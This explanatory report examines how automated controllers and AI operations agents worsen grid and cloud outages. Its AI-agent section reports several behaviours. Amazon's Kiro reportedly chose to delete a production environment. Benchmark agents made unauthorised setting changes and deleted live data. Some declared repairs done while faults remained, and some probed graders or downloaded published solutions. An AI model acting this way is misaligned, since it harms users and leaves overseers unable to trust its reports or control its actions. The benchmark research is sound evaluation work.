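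NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* examines an incident on 10 July 2024. NERC sets reliability standards for the North American power grid. At about 7 pm, a transmission line's lightning protection device failed and caused a short circuit. Automatic equipment disconnected the line and then tried to reconnect it, because most such faults clear by themselves. This one was permanent, so each attempt caused another voltage dip nearby. Six dips occurred in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds.

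During such voltage dips, data centres run their servers on batteries and normally return to the grid once the voltage recovers. Some also count the dips and typically switch to backup power after three within one minute, staying on it until staff reconnect them to the grid by hand. In this incident, the third dip came about 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts (MW) of demand then left the grid and stayed off for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, all from data centres.

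NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between the reconnection attempts and the counting rule. The utility's and the data centres' equipment worked as designed, but their owners had set it up separately. By NERC's timings, no one-minute period contained more than four dips, so the rule would not have been triggered with a threshold of five. That threshold would also keep a site connected for longer when the grid really was failing.

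The number of dips was a proxy for whether the grid could supply the site reliably. The count was accurate, but the dips came from a single line that the grid's protection was already handling. Disconnecting may have been harmless for each site, but it harmed the shared grid because when demand disappears suddenly, generators produce more power than customers are using, and frequency and voltage rise. The voltage reached 7 percent above normal and operators had to bring it down, though NERC found no serious danger. The incident was therefore at most a mild proxy failure, and it was not a cascading outage.

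A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. In *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, Wharton (2026) reports for PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and neighbouring areas, that about 3,800 MW of demand switched to backup power after another line fault. This was roughly 22 percent of demand in the area served by Dominion, the local utility. Dominion's preliminary timeline shows a loss of 2,970 MW, then another 1,099 MW about a minute later, which together slightly exceed the overall estimate. The event was a small cascade of protective actions. PJM says that the voltage rose when the first sites left the grid, which made more sites leave.

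The line repeatedly reconnected and tripped in the 24 seconds between the fault and the first loss. This would fit a rule that counts dips, but PJM and Dominion haven't said that such a rule was responsible. PJM restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes, and the sites returned within half an hour.

PJM official Emanuel Bernabeu said that data centres "are disconnecting too early". His complaint is fair from the grid's perspective, but site operators also have reason to be cautious. A week earlier, a 3-millisecond voltage drop had led to an outage of nearly 15 hours at a Google site in the Netherlands. Google Cloud (2026) attributes the outage to the drop and to a breaker that then tripped as protection. The site lost cooling, and Google had to power down servers to prevent damage, according to w.media's *Electrical fault knocked out Google Cloud’s Netherlands zone*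 (2026). Disconnecting during a voltage dip shifts the risk from a site's own customers to everyone on the grid.

This difference in incentives is a good argument for a common standard. In *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, slides presented for NERC, Bauer (2025) called for more awareness of the "3 strikes you're out" approach, and NERC (2026) later reviewed similar behaviour at cryptocurrency mines. According to Wharton, NERC must submit its first standards for large computing sites to the federal energy regulator by 31 December 2026. They are due to cover connection requirements and the data grid planners need, but not how severe a dip a site must tolerate, which NERC expects to add in 2027. Its draft rules would also require owners and operators to register if their site is 50 MW or more and connects at high voltage.

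Even with a minimum standard, every site could still disconnect from the grid at the same instant once conditions became bad enough. Operators could reduce that risk by giving sites different thresholds, much as random delays keep programs from all retrying together. NERC also advises agreeing on how quickly sites may reconnect, because thousands of megawatts of demand returning at once would disturb the grid again.

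### A live wire at Google's London site

On 20 October 2026, a power failure disabled one of the three zones in Google's London region. Google Cloud (2026) explains in its incident report that the site has two main electricity feeds, A and B. Batteries can power the site for about five minutes, and diesel generators take over in a longer power cut. A small industrial computer, called a programmable logic controller, is supposed to start the generators when the feeds fail.

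Staff had opened the breaker on feed B for repairs, so feed A was supplying the whole site. At 6:53 am, an underground cable outside the site failed and cut off feed A. Neither feed was now delivering power to the servers, but the generator controller's voltage sensors were on the utility's side of the breakers, where feed B was still live. The controller therefore registered a healthy supply and did not start the generators. The backup controller used the same logic and sensors.

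Staff tried to move the site to another supply remotely, but the controller blocked the transfer because of the same reading. The batteries ran out at about 7:00. Staff eventually connected the site to a standby supply, and power began to return at 7:54.

Voltage on the utility's side is a good proxy for a working supply only while the breakers are closed, and one had been opened for repairs. Google describes the problem as a design flaw in the sensing and a misconfiguration of the controller, so some of it may have been a coding error. It seems closer to a proxy failure, because the reading was accurate and the fix made the controller check the breakers' position as well as the voltage.

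The blocked transfer is the strongest part of that case because it obstructed people who were trying to restore power. The failure to start the generators left the site no worse off than it would have been without a controller. Such blocks usually exist because joining two live supplies can damage equipment. Google's new emergency procedure includes starting the generators by hand before the batteries run out.

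From 7:09, ordinary failover spread the failure by moving work to the other two zones and overloading them. Customers who had arranged to start replacement virtual machines in another zone sometimes found no capacity there.

Other controllers made the outage worse. Google's Kubernetes service was slow to add servers because the systems that create them were overloaded. BigQuery, a data analysis service, relied on an autoscaler that could not add capacity during the failover, and Google has since removed that dependency. A limit on how many BigQuery jobs could run at once was also too broad, and customers outside the failed zone saw errors on about 1 percent of some requests. Customers of the Bigtable database who kept copies in several zones switched over automatically, because the other zones had enough capacity for them.

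Google puts the main disruption at 6 hours and 8 minutes. Haranas lists banks, courts and hospitals among the organisations affected. The controllers Google describes all appear to have followed fixed rules. A learned controller that relied on the same voltage sensors could fail in the same way, especially if it had never received data from a site with one breaker open. A second copy of it would offer no more protection than Google's second controller did.

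### Outages and energy-saving controllers

No company appears to have publicly attributed an outage to an energy-saving controller, whether learned or hand-written. The closest case involving cooling software happened at AWS in Tokyo in August 2019. According to AWS's statement, reprinted in Elastic's *AWS Network connectivity issues within ap-northeast-1*, a control system failure stopped several redundant cooling systems and some servers overheated. Restoring the chillers took 2 hours and 45 minutes from the first shutdowns.

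In an account quoted by Tech Monitor, AWS later traced this to a bug in a supplier's software. The control system stopped responding because it exchanged too many messages with the cooling equipment while switching from one host computer to another. The software was not optimising for an energy target when it failed.

The absence of a public case is only weak evidence that energy-saving controllers are safe. Companies don't always explain their cooling failures. When The Next Web published *AWS was hit by overheating in northern Virginia* after a failure in May 2026, Amazon had not said why the cooling had failed to keep up. Even a full explanation may cover only the machine that broke. If a chiller fails when the room is already warm, and the servers overheat in six minutes instead of nine, the chiller is the obvious cause, and few readers of the report would ask why the room was warm. To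 tell how much the controller contributed, investigators would need its records from the hours before the failure, including how warm it had let the room get and which backup equipment it had switched off.

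## AI agents given operations work: disputed incidents and benchmark results

The controllers in the outages described so far could take only a few kinds of action, and Microsoft said AI played no part in its November 2026 outage. Several cloud operators now use AI agents to diagnose and sometimes repair faults. One widely reported incident at AWS involved such an agent, but Amazon disputes that the agent was to blame. Most of the measured evidence comes from tests in which researchers break a small cluster of machines and ask an agent to fix it.

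### Open-ended actions and a goal in words

An autoscaler changes the number of servers, whereas an agent can run almost any command its permissions allow. It might restart a program, edit a setting or delete a database. Its goal is usually a written instruction such as "fix the failing checkout page", which doesn't list everything that must keep working in the meantime.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested whether agents given harmless but incomplete operations instructions would act on the wrong target or do more than the user intended. Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026), in *Incident-Arena*, report that these agents did so in 55.8 to 67.8 percent of runs. The instructions were deliberately vague, so the rate in everyday work may well be lower.

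An agent also has to decide when it has finished, and it often uses the disappearance of an error message or alert as a proxy. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recreated a real incident at a university computing centre, where staff had rebuilt a server and its new identity no longer matched the one in a central registry. Some agents stopped when they saw that the registry listed the server as "approved". The registry still held the old key, so users still couldn't get their data.

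### The Cost Explorer interruption of December 2025

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, stopped working in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported on the interruption in February 2026, citing four people familiar with it. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises that report, engineers had let Amazon's AI coding tool Kiro make changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The tool had the same permissions as the engineers, who didn't need the second person's approval that AWS normally requires.

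Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. The engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected, and the company said any developer tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same problem. It called the AI tools' involvement a coincidence and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them. By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts. Amazon also said the interruption affected none of its hundreds of other services and prompted no customer inquiries.

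Both sides agree that Cost Explorer failed in one region, an AI tool was involved, and someone's permissions were too broad. Amazon calls the event brief but doesn't give a duration, and in its published reply it neither confirms nor denies that Kiro chose to delete the environment.

Amazon and the newspaper's sources disagree mainly about the cause, and could both be partly right. The permissions made the deletion possible, and the newspaper's sources say Kiro chose it. Amazon's strongest point is that a correctly configured role would have prevented the outage, whether a person or Kiro chose the deletion. But the role doesn't explain why Kiro would choose it. According to The Decoder, Amazon's new safeguards, which include mandatory peer review, are hard to square with its claim of user error. The safeguards seem weak evidence either way, because peer review is also a normal remedy for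 human mistakes.

The instruction the engineer gave Kiro and the log of commands and approvals would settle much of this dispute. If the engineer asked for the deletion or approved it knowing what it would do, "user error" is a fair description. If Kiro chose it alone because a fresh environment would pass its checks, and those checks ignored how long users would wait, the outage was a proxy failure. To test the claim of coincidence, Amazon would need to compare how often agents and engineers with the same permissions cause outages, and one or two incidents are too few for that.

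The newspaper's sources also described an earlier disruption. Jacobs, in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, writes that three employees linked it to Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI tools. Amazon told the Financial Times that the incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service, and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements can be true if the tool disrupted only an internal system.

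In March 2026, Business Insider reported that Amazon had tightened its controls on code after several outages, one of them caused by AI. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) cites that report as an example of faulty AI-written code, which is a different problem from an agent acting on a running system.

*Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) gives a first-hand account of a smaller case. The researchers had to reinstall the program that ran their agents after it disappeared during testing. One agent's behaviour could also trigger a bug in this program, an ordinary coding error. Because parallel tests shared the program, every other test using it at the time then failed too. The researchers decided to give each parallel test its own copy.

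### How benchmarks score a repair

Benchmarks for operations agents typically run an application on a test cluster, introduce a fault and give an agent access to the cluster's commands. AIOpsLab (2025) counts a repair as successful if every service is up afterwards, and ITBench (2025) does so if the alert clears. Clark and colleagues point out that an agent could pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems by restarting programs in a loop, which clears the alert but leaves the fault in place.

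The SREGym benchmark has 90 problems and requires the agent to remove the fault and leave the system healthy. The stricter Incident-Arena measures the service under continuing traffic for three minutes after the agent finishes, then restarts the affected part or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair lasts. It also fails any repair that changed something outside the task.

| Test | What a pass requires | Share passed, by agent |
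|---|---|---|
| Problems from AIOpsLab and ITBench, run in SREGym | Fault gone and system healthy | 46–83% |
| New types of failure in SREGym | The same | 13–74% |
| InfraBench, 12 tasks | Every check, on some tasks including durability and clean-up | 33–78% |
| Incident-Arena, 20 tasks | Recovery under traffic, a lasting repair and no changes outside the task | 26–59% |

The tests used different tasks and models, so the lower scores further down aren't due only to stricter scoring. Incident-Arena included newer and stronger models than SREGym did, among them GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and its best configuration still failed more than a third of the time.

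The SREGym benchmark includes metastable failures. In one, a program waits only 50 milliseconds for an answer and retries up to 30 times. Under a load of 3,000 requests per second, a brief shortage of processor time sets off a retry storm that continues after the shortage ends. In the metastable problems, agents reliably found the faulty application settings, but none also identified the resource limit that interacted with them. Across all 90 problems, agents that had misdiagnosed the fault still fixed it 22 to 62 percent of the time, sometimes by matching a symptom to a familiar remedy.

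Agents also stopped too early. In Incident-Arena, 1,638 runs included every change in the reference solution, but only 59 percent of those runs passed. In about half of the rest, the only failure was that the service had not recovered when the agent declared it repaired, often because a backlog or damaged records remained. Fu and colleagues conclude that agents declare success "once the alarm is quiet". Across eight models, moving from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting raised the pass rate only from 39.2 to 43.8 percent, while the average cost of a run more than doubled.

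Stopping early is not a proxy failure by the test used here, because it leaves users no worse off than before the agent started. It could still prolong an outage if staff believe the agent and turn to other work.

### How often repairs cause new damage

Fu and colleagues compared benchmarks and report that AIOpsLab, ITBench and SREGym either lack a check for damage elsewhere in the system or don't document one. An agent could therefore pass by fixing one service in a way that damages another, as long as the damage didn't show up in the measurements used for scoring.

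Incident-Arena comes closest to measuring this. In 448 of its 3,000 runs, or about 15 percent, the agent changed a setting that the task did not permit it to change. In at least 261 of these runs, the setting belonged to a different part of the system from the fault. Many of the unauthorised changes may have been harmless. The checks were also hidden, so some agents may not have known exactly where the limits were.

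In 38 runs, the agent corrected the size of a connection pool, which limits how many connections a program keeps open to its database, and then raised the size past the permitted maximum. This kind of change could easily start a cascade, because a program with too large a pool can overload a database that other programs share.

InfraBench gives examples of more serious damage. Some agents corrected the mismatched identity at the university centre but made another server unreachable. Agents working on Cassandra, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines, deleted a live copy or wiped a machine to make it rejoin the group. Diagnosis could also do harm. In a task to recover a damaged database, 13 of the 18 agent-and-model combinations opened it at least once before saving its log of recent changes. Opening the database can discard information needed for the recovery.

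Harmful commands seem rare. An automated review flagged 27 of 16,511 recorded commands. Three of the flagged commands destroyed files and two switched off security protection. But logs existed for only 515 of the 648 scheduled runs, and Gao and colleagues warn that a command without a flag may never have been reviewed. The count also doesn't measure severity, since one deletion can do more harm than thousands of other commands.

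In the other 22 flagged commands, agents tried to examine the grading system. One agent ran the grading script and read the files containing its scores, and another downloaded the published solution. This is close to adversarial Goodhart, in which the party being measured exploits the metric. An agent that looks for the test that determines its score might also learn to satisfy an operator's health check without restoring the service.

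There is less evidence from real services. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of published research, lists an agent called DualLane with 7.1 percent agent-induced errors after more than a year in production. The review cautions that every such report comes from the operator that built the agent. Agent-induced errors also may not have harmed any users.

### A language model as the autoscaler

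Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAIR*, gave a language model a narrower job. Their system scales services that process images, text or video in several stages, some of them on graphics processors (GPUs). Every 30 seconds, the model receives the current readings and up to 15 past decisions with their rewards, then chooses what to change. Unlike most learned autoscalers, it needs no training in advance. The reward has five parts:

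reward = latency improvement + cost saving − penalty for breaking the latency limit + bonus for acting during a violation + trade-off score

Su and colleagues compared SAIR with a fixed number of servers and three hand-written autoscalers, on four services with three traffic patterns each. They measured P99 latency, the time within which 99 percent of requests finish. SAIR had the lowest P99 latency in all 12 tests, by 6 to 50 percent, and the lowest or joint-lowest cost.

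The largest reported saving, 97 percent, comes from one test and is measured against a hand-written rule that cost about 22 times as much as keeping the number of servers fixed. Compared with the fixed number, SAIR saved about 40 percent. The cost figures assume that other programs can use any GPU capacity SAIR gives up, which is true only on shared machines.

The weights in the reward mattered, as they did for other learned autoscalers. When the researchers gave cost more weight, P99 latency on the image service rose by 27 percent. The published formula also leaves room for a proxy failure with the original weights. The trade-off score is at least 1 for any result that no earlier result beats on both latency and cost. The cheapest result so far always qualifies, however slow it is. The penalty for exceeding the latency limit is:

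penalty = (latency ÷ limit)² − 1

Suppose latency is 1.3 times the limit and the model removes a server without changing latency. The penalty is 0.69. If the service is now cheaper than ever, the trade-off score is at least 1, so the total is positive and SAIR saves the decision as a success. The bonus for acting during a violation depends on the size of the change, not its direction, so removing a server earns the same bonus as adding one. Su and colleagues don't report SAIR doing this, and its low latency suggests that it seldom did.

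SAIR stores only decisions with a positive reward, so it gives the model no examples of actions that went badly. In the tests, storing every decision made latency 12 percent worse. In a real service, though, the model might repeat a rare and serious mistake because it has no record of the first one. SAIR also makes at least 5 percent of its decisions at random, about six an hour, to try out new actions.

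Two hand-written safeguards limit the damage. Under its instructions, the model must "trust the latency" and add capacity if responses are too slow while utilisation is low. This rule would probably have stopped a scale-down like Slack's in January 2021. A separate program lets the model add or remove at most two copies of a program at a time and makes it wait two minutes between reductions, so cutting a stage from eight copies to one takes at least six minutes.

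The tests of SAIR were small, with two GPUs and three repetitions. Traffic varied, but no component failed. SAIR's reward includes nothing about other services, so these results can't show whether it would overload a shared database.

### Permissions, reversible actions and review

Narrow permissions are the most obvious safeguard, and by either account of the Kiro incident they would have prevented the deletion. But the agents in Incident-Arena made unauthorised changes even though they had access only to selected controls. An agent that can edit a setting to repair it can usually also set it to a harmful value, so limits on the values matter too. SAIR's limits are easy to write because it has only a few possible actions. Writing limits for every command a repair agent might need would be much harder.

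Another approach is to make actions reversible. Stratus, a system of several cooperating agents, can return the service to a safe state when a repair fails. According to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, it repaired at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents on AIOpsLab and ITBench. It also had the highest repair rate in SREGym, at 78.5 percent, which Clark and colleagues credit to the same ability to undo and retry. But some actions can't be undone. Recreating a deleted environment doesn't give users back the hours they lost. The system also needs a measurement to detect failed repairs. If it relies on an alert, it will keep a harmful repair that silences the alert.

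AWS responded to the Cost Explorer interruption by requiring peer review for access to production systems (those that customers use). The Stack noted that Amazon didn't say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers agents.

The usual objection to human review, that it removes much of the speed that made automation attractive, is stronger for scaling than for repairs. SAIR makes 120 scaling decisions an hour, too many for a person to check individually. Repairs take longer anyway. In SREGym, Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, took about 12 minutes on average to finish a repair when there were no unrelated disturbances. A reviewer who answers within five minutes would extend that to up to about 17 minutes. If the reviewer is asleep and takes half an hour to answer, the repair would take about 42 minutes, and a cascade can spread a long way in that time.

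Agents can keep much of their speed if people review only the changes they make. In SREGym, 60 to 72 percent of the agents' actions only read the state of the cluster, and agents ran about 19 to 28 of these read-only commands before changing anything. The gains reported from real services are also largely in diagnosis. One agent, XiHe, assisted with more than 3,000 incidents in a year and cut the time to find the cause by about a quarter. Staff could keep that benefit while making every change themselves. Diagnosis took three hours in Microsoft's outage, so a faster diagnosis might have saved far more time than the few minutes lost to review.

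Review also depends on the reviewer noticing what is wrong. If an agent asks for approval dozens of times a day and is nearly always right, people may start approving without reading. But a reviewer who rejected every repair based on a wrong diagnosis would also block the many that would have worked anyway.

A reasonable compromise is to let agents make small, reversible changes without approval but require it for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting an environment. Someone then has to decide in advance which actions are safe, which can depend on the state of the whole system. Restarting one program is usually harmless, but restarting a cache can overload the database behind it.

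## Collections of incidents: how common these failures are and how causes are assigned

Companies tend to publish detailed reports only on large or unusual outages, so the incidents in the earlier sections can't show how common proxy failures are, and nobody appears to have counted them. The closest evidence is a 2022 study of metastable failures and an annual survey of data-centre operators. Neither records whether a controller followed its proxy correctly, or whether its rules were hand-written or learned.

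### The 2022 study of metastable failures

To find out how often overloads outlast their trigger, Huang and colleagues searched post-mortem collections, weekly outage digests and the incident pages of large cloud companies. The total was more than 600 public reports, according to slides about the study (Huang, 2022).

The researchers looked for a temporary trigger, repairs typical of an overload (such as load shedding) and, most importantly, a process that made the problem worse and continued after the trigger had gone. Many reports lacked detail, so the researchers used their own judgement and marked several cases as only plausible.

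"Metastable Failures in the Wild" covers 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure had four each, and nine were at other organisations. The remaining case came from inside Twitter, where two of the researchers worked.

| Feature | Finding |
|---|---|
| Duration | About 10 minutes to 73.5 hours, with a median of about 5.6 hours |
| Triggers | About 45% came from engineers' errors, including undetected bugs; load spikes played a part in about 35% of incidents |
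| Several triggers at once | About 45% of incidents |
| Sustaining loop | Retries in more than half of incidents |
| Recovery | Load shedding in more than 55% of incidents |

The median covers the 18 incidents with a stated duration. The paper's text gives 1.5 hours as the shortest duration, but its list includes two shorter ones.

The 21 failures are about 3.5 percent of the reports searched. The share is much higher among the most serious outages. Huang and colleagues class at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages over a decade, or 27 percent, as metastable. Their total of 15 matches the number of public summaries AWS lists for events from April 2011 to December 2021. Both percentages are probably too low, because a short report may not mention the loop. The AWS figure is also imprecise, since 4 cases in 15 are consistent with a long-run share anywhere from about 11 to 52 percent.

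AWS has published three more summaries since then. One covers the October 2025 outage, in which the system that renewed EC2's leases stayed overloaded after DynamoDB recovered. Counting that outage brings the total to at least 5 of 18.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that looking for overload misses some metastable failures, such as the one at the gaming platform, where the number of active servers kept rising and falling. They also cite a failure in Hadoop, a data-processing system, where a missed heartbeat set off recovery work that interfered with handling heartbeats.

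Most of the failures in the 2022 study are not clearly proxy failures, since retries usually come from the programs that call a service rather than from a controller. In at least two, both at AWS databases, servers automatically took themselves out of service during an overload. But many of the descriptions are only a few words long, so two in 21 is not a useful estimate of how common proxy failures are. None of the descriptions mentions a learned controller or an AI agent.

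Newer collections are less systematic. Haranas lists the ten biggest cloud outages of 2026, and includes drone strikes on AWS data centres. Haranas attributes the year's major incidents mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems, but a list chosen by size can't show how common any cause is.

### Uptime Institute's survey

Uptime Institute certifies data centres and surveys the people who run them. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) combines two of its surveys with a database of publicly reported outages. One, the *2026 Resiliency Survey* (Uptime Institute, 2026), had 1,035 respondents, including more than 450 operators. The other, from 2025, included more than 800 operators.

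Half of the operators in the 2025 survey had experienced an impactful outage in the past three years, the lowest share since at least 2020. Of the 96 people who answered a question about the cause of their most recent one, 45 percent blamed power, down from 54 percent a year earlier. The sample is small, so part of the fall may be chance. When asked about IT services more broadly in the 2026 survey, respondents most often blamed networking.

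In Uptime's data, configuration and change-management failures are the most common cause of network outages. Software and firmware faults now cause more system outages than configuration mistakes do. Software and configuration errors are also the most common explanation for outages at outside providers such as cloud companies.

Donnellan and colleagues suggest that automated failover and traffic rerouting may help explain why nearly one in five survey respondents had no IT service outages in three years. They also say that network automation increases the risk of configuration errors and cascading failures. Both claims are plausible, but the survey did not measure either effect.

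The categories can't isolate proxy failures because they mostly name the part that failed, and in a proxy failure the controller works as designed. Google's London outage would probably count as a power failure, although the generator controller misjudged the supply. Uptime's list of major outages attributes AWS's October 2025 outage to a networking and configuration error. It mentions the cascading failures that followed, but not the health checks that removed working machines. The closest category is "controls failure", one of the options for power outages, but it could include both a broken controller and one that correctly followed a misleading reading.

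The questions about human error have a similar problem. In the 2026 survey, 92 percent of respondents said that human error had contributed at least slightly to their significant outages, so the category is too broad to distinguish one kind of outage from another.

### What the reports leave out

AWS promises a public summary only after an event that affects many customers, such as a total power failure or the loss of a significant share of a service's infrastructure. Huang and colleagues found that large providers publish because many paying customers hold them accountable, while smaller companies often choose to be open until they grow large enough to attract attackers. Uptime's public database is also skewed towards large services and countries with open media. Donnellan and colleagues rate the accuracy of public reports as poor and use them mainly to follow trends.

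The companies that write these reports may owe customers compensation or face lawsuits, which could bias the causes they report. A rare software bug is easier to admit than years of running with too little spare capacity, since the company can say it has fixed the bug. Companies could also overstate the role of an automated system if blaming it draws attention away from the managers who approved it. Staff may also prefer a simple explanation. Kitchen Soap's *Each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012), a blog post on running web services, notes that engineers who find failure uncomfortable to discuss may want to finish the investigation quickly.

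The largest gap in these collections is failures that did not become outages. Failures are common in large systems, as Isaacs and colleagues point out, and engineers build in many protections against them. When a protection works, there is usually no outage to report. Uptime holds confidential records of incidents, many of them near misses, but leaves the near misses out of its published analysis.

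Suppose a group of services has 100 outages a year, each lasting an hour, when staff redirect traffic by hand. After they automate failover, there are only 10 outages a year, and failover made 8 of them worse. A reader of the incident reports would find automation at fault in 80 percent of outages, even though outages had fallen by 90 percent. But if each of the 10 lasts 12 hours, total downtime has risen from 100 hours a year to 120.

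The collections therefore can't show whether automation makes services less reliable. The falling outage rate in Uptime's surveys can't show this either, because operators also improved equipment, monitoring and training. A fair test would compare similar services with and without a given controller, counting the times the controller helped and recording how long each outage lasted.

### Four readings of the SimpleDB outage

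In June 2014, a power loss led to an outage of more than four hours at SimpleDB, an AWS database service. According to Huang and colleagues, its storage servers regularly contacted a locking service to confirm that they were still part of the system. When the locking service became overloaded, the storage servers timed out and retried, which added to the overload. After several failed retries, they left the system and stopped serving data.

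One reading is that the proxy was wrong. The system used replies from the locking service to determine whether a server should keep working, but during the overload a missing reply was weak evidence about the server itself. On this reading, the remedy is to use better evidence or to let servers continue for longer without a reply. This is risky because a server that really has lost contact may hold outdated data.

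Another reading is that a component had a defect. Huang and colleagues say the short time limit for contacting the locking service helped to start and sustain the overload. On this reading, the remedy is to correct the time limit and test the result.

An Azure outage in July 2021 supports this reading more strongly. Engineers had rushed out code without testing it properly on the Friday before a long holiday weekend. The code used too much processor time, but light traffic hid the problem until people returned to work. Defects are attractive explanations because engineers can reproduce them and show that a repair works.

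SimpleDB's locking service may also have had too little headroom. Huang and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that a service always recovers once its trigger has gone if:

normal load < normal capacity ÷ largest possible amplification

If programs retry each request at most twice, the load can at most triple. A service that can handle 900 requests per second is then safe below 300, provided the overload doesn't also reduce its capacity. In one incident, a database cluster running at 10 to 30 percent of capacity recovered by itself after a severe trigger. The remedy is to add capacity or reduce load. Autoscaling can add capacity, but Huang and colleagues say it may be too slow and can be extremely expensive when a lost cache multiplies the load by 100.

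Bronson and colleagues would instead blame the sustaining loop, and the formula supports this view. If engineers ban all retries, the safe load in the example rises from 300 to 900 without new servers. Brooker (2021) called their argument uncontroversial, but Farahbakhsh and colleagues have since disputed it. They put more weight on the order in which components act, so they would serve original requests before retries.

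The remedies conflict in places:

| Reading of the SimpleDB outage | Remedy | Possible conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proxy | Let servers stay in service for longer without a reply | They may keep retrying, which feeds the loop |
| Defective setting | Correct the time limit | Another trigger can still start the loop |
| Too little headroom | Enlarge the locking service | The extra capacity looks wasteful on ordinary days |
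| Sustaining loop | Limit retries | Working servers may give up and withdraw sooner |

AWS's engineers decided to have SimpleDB's servers keep retrying instead of giving up. This kept working servers from withdrawing but removed a limit on the load they could create. About a year later, servers in another AWS database, DynamoDB, kept retrying during an overload and caused a similar failure. Huang and colleagues cite this as an example of a repair that can increase the danger, though they don't show that DynamoDB had adopted SimpleDB's change.

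A loop between long queues and garbage collection caused the same kind of slowdown many times at Twitter. The engineers' remedy depended on which measurement they happened to notice. When they saw high latency, they made the services behind it faster. When they saw long garbage collection, they changed the memory settings, and when they saw busy processors, they added servers. Each change made the service less vulnerable, so all the diagnoses were useful.

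### The case against a single root cause

In *How Complex Systems Fail*, the physician Richard Cook argues that serious accidents require several failures, each too small to cause one alone. He says that naming a single root cause is "fundamentally wrong" and attributes the habit to a social need to blame something specific. He also warns that people who know the outcome overestimate how obvious the danger was. This bias may have influenced another Uptime result, in which 87 percent of operators who had suffered an impactful outage said that better management, processes or configuration would have prevented it.

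An experiment by Huang and colleagues illustrates Cook's argument. They ran a database at about 6,200 requests per second and cut its main server's processor time by 80 percent for 10 seconds. Retries kept the database overloaded afterwards, and it completed only about 600 requests per second. But it recovered when the cut was 78 percent, when it lasted 9 seconds, or when the normal load was about 30 percent lower. The size of the cut, its duration and the load were all necessary for the failure.

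Some contributors are more worth fixing than others. Shortening one slowdown by a second prevents one particular failure, while limiting retries would protect against many combinations of trigger and load. The 2022 study found the same kind of loop in more than half of its incidents, though Cook may be right that an identical accident is already very unlikely to recur, because the hidden flaws in a system keep changing.

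Cook's warning that remedies often add complexity seems better supported. After an outage at Spotify, engineers added detailed logging of failed requests to understand retries. In a later outage, the logging added work to each retry and worsened the overload.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part quickly affects others. Extra safety devices can add to the complexity. His argument supports looser connections between services, such as barriers that keep an overload in one region. As the Microsoft outage showed, such barriers can conflict with sharing spare capacity.

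Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified. She asks why the system's controls, including its managers and procedures, didn't keep it within safe limits. One possible answer is that a controller's model of the system no longer matched reality. This resembles a proxy failure, but she would also ask who chose the measurement and why nobody reviewed it. The remedy may then include changing who is responsible for a shared dependency, as well as changing the code.

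### Are AI-found flaws causing more outages?

In November 2026, Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), United Airlines and the bank JPMorgan Chase had outages within days of one another. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the US Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, ruled out cyberattacks. He said the authorities believed the disruptions occurred because companies were patching flaws "on much larger scale" than before.

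The proposed mechanism is reasonable. AI models have found thousands of software vulnerabilities in recent months, and attackers could use such models to find the same flaws. Companies therefore have more fixes to release and less time to test each one. Walker (2026) adds in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* that engineers who write code faster with AI can overwhelm the people who review it. David Woods, an emeritus professor of systems engineering, told her that organisations were cutting out cross-checks and stress tests.

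The explanations for the individual outages provide much less support. Walker writes that most were attributed to patching, but the same article lists more varied causes. Chase blamed an internal software bug, and United cited only "a technology problem". The FAA said that a flood of network traffic had destabilised old equipment. Microsoft's defect did come from a fix, but that fix had been running for months before the outage, and Microsoft hasn't said that AI found the problem it was meant to solve.

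Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that the incidents had very little in common. She said they were cascading failures, a decades-old kind of problem unrelated to AI-written code. Her comments address the Homeland Security Secretary's claim that AI systems that write code may be contributing, but careful human programmers could still cause more outages if flaws found by AI forced them to hurry.

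The outage counts don't settle the question either. Walker reports nearly 6 million US complaints to Downdetector in the week ending 16 November, the highest weekly total in a year. But complaints measure how many people noticed an outage, and Microsoft's outage alone affected a very large number of people. There were three major outages in the preceding 30 days, compared with a typical five. If such outages occur independently at an average of five a month, about a quarter of months would have three or fewer, so the lower count isn't good evidence of an improvement.

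A real effect could also be hard to detect. Suppose that faulty patches cause a tenth of major outages and that companies double the number of patches without making each one riskier. The average would rise from 5 outages a month to 5.5. Distinguishing that rise from chance would take roughly 14 years of data from before the change and another 14 from after it.

Uptime's figures can't yet show whether the claim is true. Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026) again found fewer operators reporting an impactful outage, but its question covers the previous three years, so any outages caused by a recent surge in patching would barely change the result. A better test would compare the number of outages per patch for urgent security fixes and for routine ones. Companies have the records to do this but seldom publish them.

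The claim is plausible but so far unproven. Even if it is right, slowing down would not necessarily make services more reliable. Donnellan and colleagues list a 2025 ransomware attack that stopped online sales at the retailer Marks & Spencer for 46 days, far longer than any of the metastable failures in the 2022 study.
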